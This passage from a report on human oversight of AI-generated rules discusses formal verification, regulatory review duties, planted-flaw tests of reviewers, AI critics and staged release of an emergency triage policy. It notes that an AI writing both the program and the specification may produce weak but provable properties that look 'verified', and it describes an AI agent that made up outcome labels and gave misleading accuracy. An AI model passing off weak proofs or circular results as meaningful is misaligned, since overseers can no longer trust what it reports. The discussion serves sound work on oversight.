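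The paths suggest why the exercise achieved so little. When a specification was invalid, people who got it wrong were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed it than people who got it right. They understood the specification well enough to find three winning paths, which allowed them to approve it. The procedure required people who wanted to approve to collect confirming examples, as people do when they guess the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6 and test only numbers that fit their guess.

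One participant instead imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. This approach looks for the worst behaviour a specification permits. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people whose jobs involve searching for loopholes, such as lawyers or compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic. They also suggest that software could show reviewers unusual cases.

### Proofs that nobody needs to read

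AI systems can now write both specifications and mathematical proofs. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof, so reviewers no longer have to. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof, which ran to 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's AI model, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

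A person must still confirm that the computer has checked the right statement, but in this case the statement is short:

if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½

Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians defined long before AI existed, and they have agreed since the nineteenth century on what the hypothesis says. A reviewer can compare the formal version with any textbook, and so can thousands of other people.

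Software usually has no such textbook statement. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic (October 2026) reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One of these proofs, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

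This guarantee is valuable, but it doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program can give a wrong answer without any memory error. Whether the limit on input size is high enough depends on how people use the library, which no proof checker can determine. Someone who knows the software has to judge this for each library, whereas the Riemann hypothesis is a single well-known statement.

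A statement can also be correct, proved and nearly worthless. Suppose an AI writes a program that sorts a list, together with this specification:

each item in the output is no larger than the next

If the specification for a sorting program only requires the output to be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no items in the wrong order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Similarly, the contradictory infusion pump described at the start of the report can never run, so an AI could prove that it never gives an overdose.

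An AI that writes the program, the specification and the proof could produce weak specifications without intending to mislead, since weak properties are usually easier to prove than strong ones. The proof checker would still accept the proofs. A reviewer who sees the word "verified" may look less closely at the specification, although it is the only part that still needs human judgment.

None of the experiments described here used specifications written by a language model, so it isn't clear whether they would be easier or harder to judge. A model can explain a formula in fluent English, but the participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had accurate English versions and did no better with them. If the explanation is wrong, for example by describing the sorting program as "returning the list in order", the reviewer may approve a property that nobody has proved.

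Missing requirements are often the more serious danger. Hurley and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observes that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. A proof rules out implementation errors, but if a pump's requirements don't cover patients with failing kidneys, the software can meet every requirement and still harm those patients.

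## What approval duties demand and which procedures could meet them

Laws and official guidance already call for people to oversee or challenge algorithms. Each relies on an assumption about what those people can notice, and some of these assumptions fit the evidence better than others. Institutions can add procedures that make up for some of what reviewers miss.

### What the rules expect of reviewers

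Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, whose official text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include credit scoring and emergency patient triage, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

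These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

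The power to override helps when an error is gross. In a simulation, intensive care doctors stopped most of the extreme doses. Awareness of automation bias protects people less. Physicians trained to evaluate AI output still did worse when a model's advice was wrong, and the bankers who were warned that their system might lead them to discriminate followed it anyway. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Article 14 also concerns systems in use, so it gives a hospital little help with reviewing a rule before using it.

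In the US, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that advises clinicians depends partly on whether they can review it. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. The FDA revised its interpretation twice in January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, recommends that developers describe the inputs, method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the software show when an input is missing or unexpected. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

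Missing values distorted several of the hospital models described earlier, so the FDA has good reason to want missing values disclosed. But a clinician could have all this information, and plenty of time, and still accept a flawed recommendation. Doctors in Münster could read risk functions but barely agreed on which to keep, and dermatology physicians often gave up a right answer when they thought a citation supported a wrong one. This matters because the FDA does not review software that meets the criteria. The FDA cites only a 2004 paper for its claim that urgency increases automation bias, whereas a recent pathology experiment found no clear increase in how often the bias occurred under time pressure.

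US bank supervisors replaced their 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis of a model by people with suitable expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The guidance mainly concerns banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices. It excludes generative and agentic AI, on which the agencies plan to request information, according to KPMG (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

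The bank guidance fits the evidence best because it doesn't depend on reading alone. It also calls for banks to test models on new data and compare predictions with what happened. But it defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial consequences. A proxy for birthplace that predicts repayment may cost the bank nothing, so a validator who applied only this definition could approve a rule that uses it. The EU's 2026 regulation is more useful for finding such proxies because it lets organisations that use AI process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Without such data, a lender may be unable to find a proxy.

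Expertise also guarantees less than one might expect. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to build a model with an AI agent that would predict which employees would leave. The data didn't record who had left. Without intervention, the agent made up this information from some of the variables, then used the same variables to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% didn't show whether the model could predict real departures.

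Eleven of the 15 participants who trained a model submitted one with this flaw. Two of the 20 participants recognised the circularity, and both were among the eight with the most expertise in data science. Three of those eight scored zero on the researchers' measure of understanding. Experts with low scores had left most of the work to the agent. Participants who understood their model well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the rest. An institution that judges reviewers by how quickly they finish may therefore favour those with a poorer understanding of the model.

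### Planting flaws to measure reviewers

None of these three texts requires an institution to measure how many flaws its reviewers find. Medical journals have measured this, and their results are a useful benchmark. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to 607 BMJ reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or roughly 30%.

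The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues had also trained some of the reviewers, but this helped only slightly. ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on peer review, reports that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

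Other tests were also discouraging. *The Peer Review Process* describes one from 1998 in which no reviewer found more than five of eight planted errors. In another, cited in *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68% of reviewers didn't notice that a paper's results didn't support its conclusions. A doctor who has to give a verdict on every rule might do better than a journal reviewer, who can comment on whatever seems important. But a learned rule comes with no reasons, whereas a paper explains its methods.

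A hospital could test its own reviewers in the same way. Someone outside the panel would alter some rules, for example by reversing a direction or deleting a condition, and mix them with the originals. The hospital could then count how many altered rules each reviewer flagged. It could also check the reviewer's other objections and count how many were to sound rules. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests AI reviewers with flaws planted in machine-learning experiments, includes a check that the flaws are fair. People see the original and altered designs side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it is valid and consequential.

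The main drawback is the time required, because a small test measures a reviewer's hit rate imprecisely. If a reviewer finds 6 of 10 planted flaws, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Finding 24 of 40 narrows the range to between 45% and 74%, but at the Münster team's pace of three minutes per function, reviewing 40 extra rules would take two hours.

The test also gives a rough estimate of what reviewers have missed:

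real flaws in total ≈ real flaws found / share of planted flaws found

If reviewers find 60% of the planted flaws and six real ones, there are probably about ten real ones, four of them still undetected. This estimate works only if the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones. The planted flaws also won't include kinds that nobody thinks of, such as an unknown change in how staff take a measurement. The hospital must also remove every altered rule before the policy goes into use.

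### What extra reviewers add

A second or third reviewer seems an obvious remedy for a low hit rate. If each of n reviewers flags a share H of the flawed rules, and their misses are unrelated, together they flag

1 − (1 − H)ⁿ

Three reviewers who each catch half the flaws would therefore catch 87.5%. If all three miss the same flaws, they catch only 50%, the same as one reviewer. False alarms accumulate too. If each reviewer wrongly flags 20% of sound rules, and one objection is enough to reject a rule, three reviewers reject 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the sound rules. The table applies these rates to 100 rules, 10 of them flawed, treating the reviewers' false alarms as unrelated.

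| Arrangement | Flawed rules caught | Sound rules rejected | Flawed share of approved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 50% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Three with unrelated misses, one objection rejects | 87.5% | 48.8% | 2.6% |
| Three with unrelated misses, two objections reject | 50% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| Three with the same blind spot, one objection rejects | 50% | 48.8% | 9.8% |

In the bottom row, the reviewers miss the same five flawed rules but object to different sound ones. Before the review, 10% of the rules were flawed. The approved rules are almost as likely to be flawed, and the hospital has lost nearly half its sound rules. Requiring two objections keeps most of the sound rules but catches no more flaws than a single reviewer would.

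The hospital could instead investigate every rule that at least one reviewer objects to. With three reviewers who miss flaws independently of one another, it would have to investigate about 53 of the 100 rules. That would take about 26 hours at half an hour per rule, but the hospital would keep the sound rules that pass investigation.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. If three reviewers each found major errors at the rate BMJ reviewers did on the first paper, and their misses were unrelated, together they would find 64% of them. The actual figure would be lower because some errors are easier to notice than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. A hospital that plants flaws can measure this overlap by having reviewers work separately and comparing their lists.

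Article 14 already requires separate checks for one kind of system, those that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must each verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. Working separately stops one reviewer from swaying another, but two people with the same training may still make the same mistake. An emergency doctor and a database manager are more likely to notice different things than two emergency doctors.

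### Predictions, data histories and counterexamples

It is inexpensive to ask experts what they expect before showing them the records. The intensive care study paid its clinicians $1,500 in total, and their answers pointed to the miscoded coma scores. But some of the rules they disputed were apparently sound, so a disagreement is a reason to investigate a rule rather than delete it.

Sometimes only someone who knows how staff recorded the data can explain an odd pattern, as with the coma scores and with the clotting tests in Münster. These are individual cases, and none of the studies compared panels with and without such a person. Still, a database manager might need only a day to explain what the database stores when nobody takes a measurement, which patients staff tend not to measure, and when methods changed. The Federal Reserve warns that vendors may not supply the underlying code or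 data, so a bank that buys a model may have nobody to ask.

Examples can help reviewers see what a rule does, but it matters who chooses them. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment drew their own example paths, but this did not clearly help them, and they often chose paths that supported a wrong answer. A program could search for the worst cases instead. Suppose a triage policy uses eight yes-or-no facts about a patient. There are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so the program can try them all and list every case in which adding a danger sign lowers the patient's priority. A doctor would then judge a few patients instead of a formula.

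None of the experiments described here tested whether counterexamples found by a program improve reviewers' verdicts. The program can find only hazards that people have already defined, as the researchers did for the four in the sepsis policy.

### AI critics

AI models can look for faults much more cheaply than a panel of doctors can. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering text or deleting information that a reader would need. The best of eleven systems found 71 errors, at about $0.30 per paper, and the worst found 30. The best system found more than twice the share of errors that the BMJ reviewers did, though the papers and errors were different. Litvak tested the systems between March and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

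Together, the systems found 93 of the 100 errors. If their misses had been unrelated, eleven systems with these scores would almost certainly have found them all. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statements that the study was registered in advance and that its authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged their absence. A missing condition in a decision rule is also an omission. An AI critic will probably identify potassium as dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, but it may overlook an exception that textbooks rarely mention.

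Repeated runs of the same model found no additional errors in Litvak's test, and agreement between runs can create false confidence. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with short programs that each contained one planted bug. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found all five textbook bugs in every run. For bugs that required specialist knowledge not found in the code, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In one case, all five runs missed a bug in the program's interpolation method, flagged an assumption about sorting instead, and declared the program correct.

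The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments and found 71 errors, but Litvak didn't check how many of the other comments were false alarms. In Liu and Yang's test on stroke models, 60% of the AI reports they could check didn't describe a real and sizeable problem. *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports a much lower figure, with about 8 of 75 findings judged false, but an AI model from the same family did the judging. The first grading also put several findings in the highest severity class, while the second put none there. A hospital therefore can't safely investigate only the objections a critic rates as most serious.

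AI critics can miss the same flaws that people do. Ma and colleagues used an AI model to help grade the participants' work, and it sometimes failed to detect the circular predictions. Human experts corrected 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on the item that covered this flaw.

A practical safeguard is to require a test with every objection, such as a specific patient for whom the rule supposedly gives a bad answer. A person or program can run the test and discard objections that fail it. Using AI critics from different developers is also more useful than running one critic repeatedly, because their blind spots overlap less.

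### Testing on new patients and staged release

Even good reviewers can't tell from reading a rule that it works only at one hospital, so rules need external validation too. The COVID-19 tree and the fainting rule both looked sensible and did worse elsewhere. External validation takes more work than a review because another hospital must supply comparable records, and it can't expose a confounder that both hospitals share.

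The Federal Reserve expects validation to come before a model's first use in most cases. If an urgent need prevents this, it advises banks to consider limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A hospital can similarly begin by running a policy silently, so that the software records its advice while staff work as usual. If the policy makes a dangerous error with one patient in 1,000, the chance of at least one such error among 3,000 patients is

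1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = 95%

Someone still has to recognise the error. Silent running is also vulnerable to the asthma problem, because staff treat the patients the policy would have sent home, and those patients do well. The hospital should therefore record who needed urgent treatment as well as who died. An asthma patient who survived because of intensive care would then be evidence against a rule that classified such patients as low risk.

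### A triage policy awaiting sign-off

Suppose an AI system proposes 40 rules for sorting patients who arrive at an emergency department into "see now", "see within an hour" and "can wait", and the head of the department must sign them. The system would probably be high-risk in the EU and a medical device in the US, where the FDA's examples of devices include an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. Either way, the hospital has to find out whether the rules are sound. The table shows four hypothetical rules that look reasonable in the records but are flawed.

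| Proposed rule | What is wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| If the ambulance crew gave oxygen, the patient can wait | Staff used to treat these patients at once, so few died | Clinicians predict a high risk before seeing the records |
| If no pain score is on record, the patient can wait | Blanks once meant a minor complaint but now include unconscious patients | The database manager explains the blanks |
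| Patients who can wait go behind every new urgent arrival | On a busy night, some are never seen | A program simulates the queue |
| If no family doctor is on file, the patient can wait | The rule mostly affects recent immigrants | Waiting times and outcomes broken down by group |

The department would begin with the clinicians' predictions, because clinicians who have read the policy can no longer predict blind. For each group of patients, five clinicians would estimate the risk with the usual care and without it. At the pace of the intensive care study, this would take each clinician about half an hour. The department would then turn to the database manager, the simulation and the breakdown by group, and the developer would correct the rules that failed.

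Three reviewers would then separately read the corrected policy, with ten altered rules mixed in. At three minutes per rule, each would need two and a half hours to read the 50 rules. Suppose that together they find six of the ten planted flaws and three real ones. The best estimate would then be that the policy had five real flaws, two of which the reviewers missed. But the hit rate is so uncertain that they could have missed as many as seven, or perhaps none. AI critics from two developers could look for the remaining flaws at little cost, provided that each objection comes with a patient case that staff can use to test it.

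Next, the hospital would test the policy on another hospital's records and run it silently. At 200 arrivals a day, the silent run would cover 3,000 patients in 15 days. In the first stage of real use, the policy would be allowed to move patients up the queue but never below the place a nurse had given them. An undetected "can wait" flaw would then do little direct harm. Moving some patients up would still delay others, so the hospital would need to track everyone's waiting time before letting the policy lower anyone's priority.

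The department head could sign for each stage separately. Each approval would name the hospital, the patients and the permitted use, and would lapse if something relevant changed, such as the way nurses record pain. The head would also need what the bank guidance calls standing, since a signature means little if management has already fixed the launch date. During each stage, staff would log every override under the rule that produced the rejected advice. If ten nurses on different shifts each rejected the same advice once, the department head would then see ten objections to one rule.
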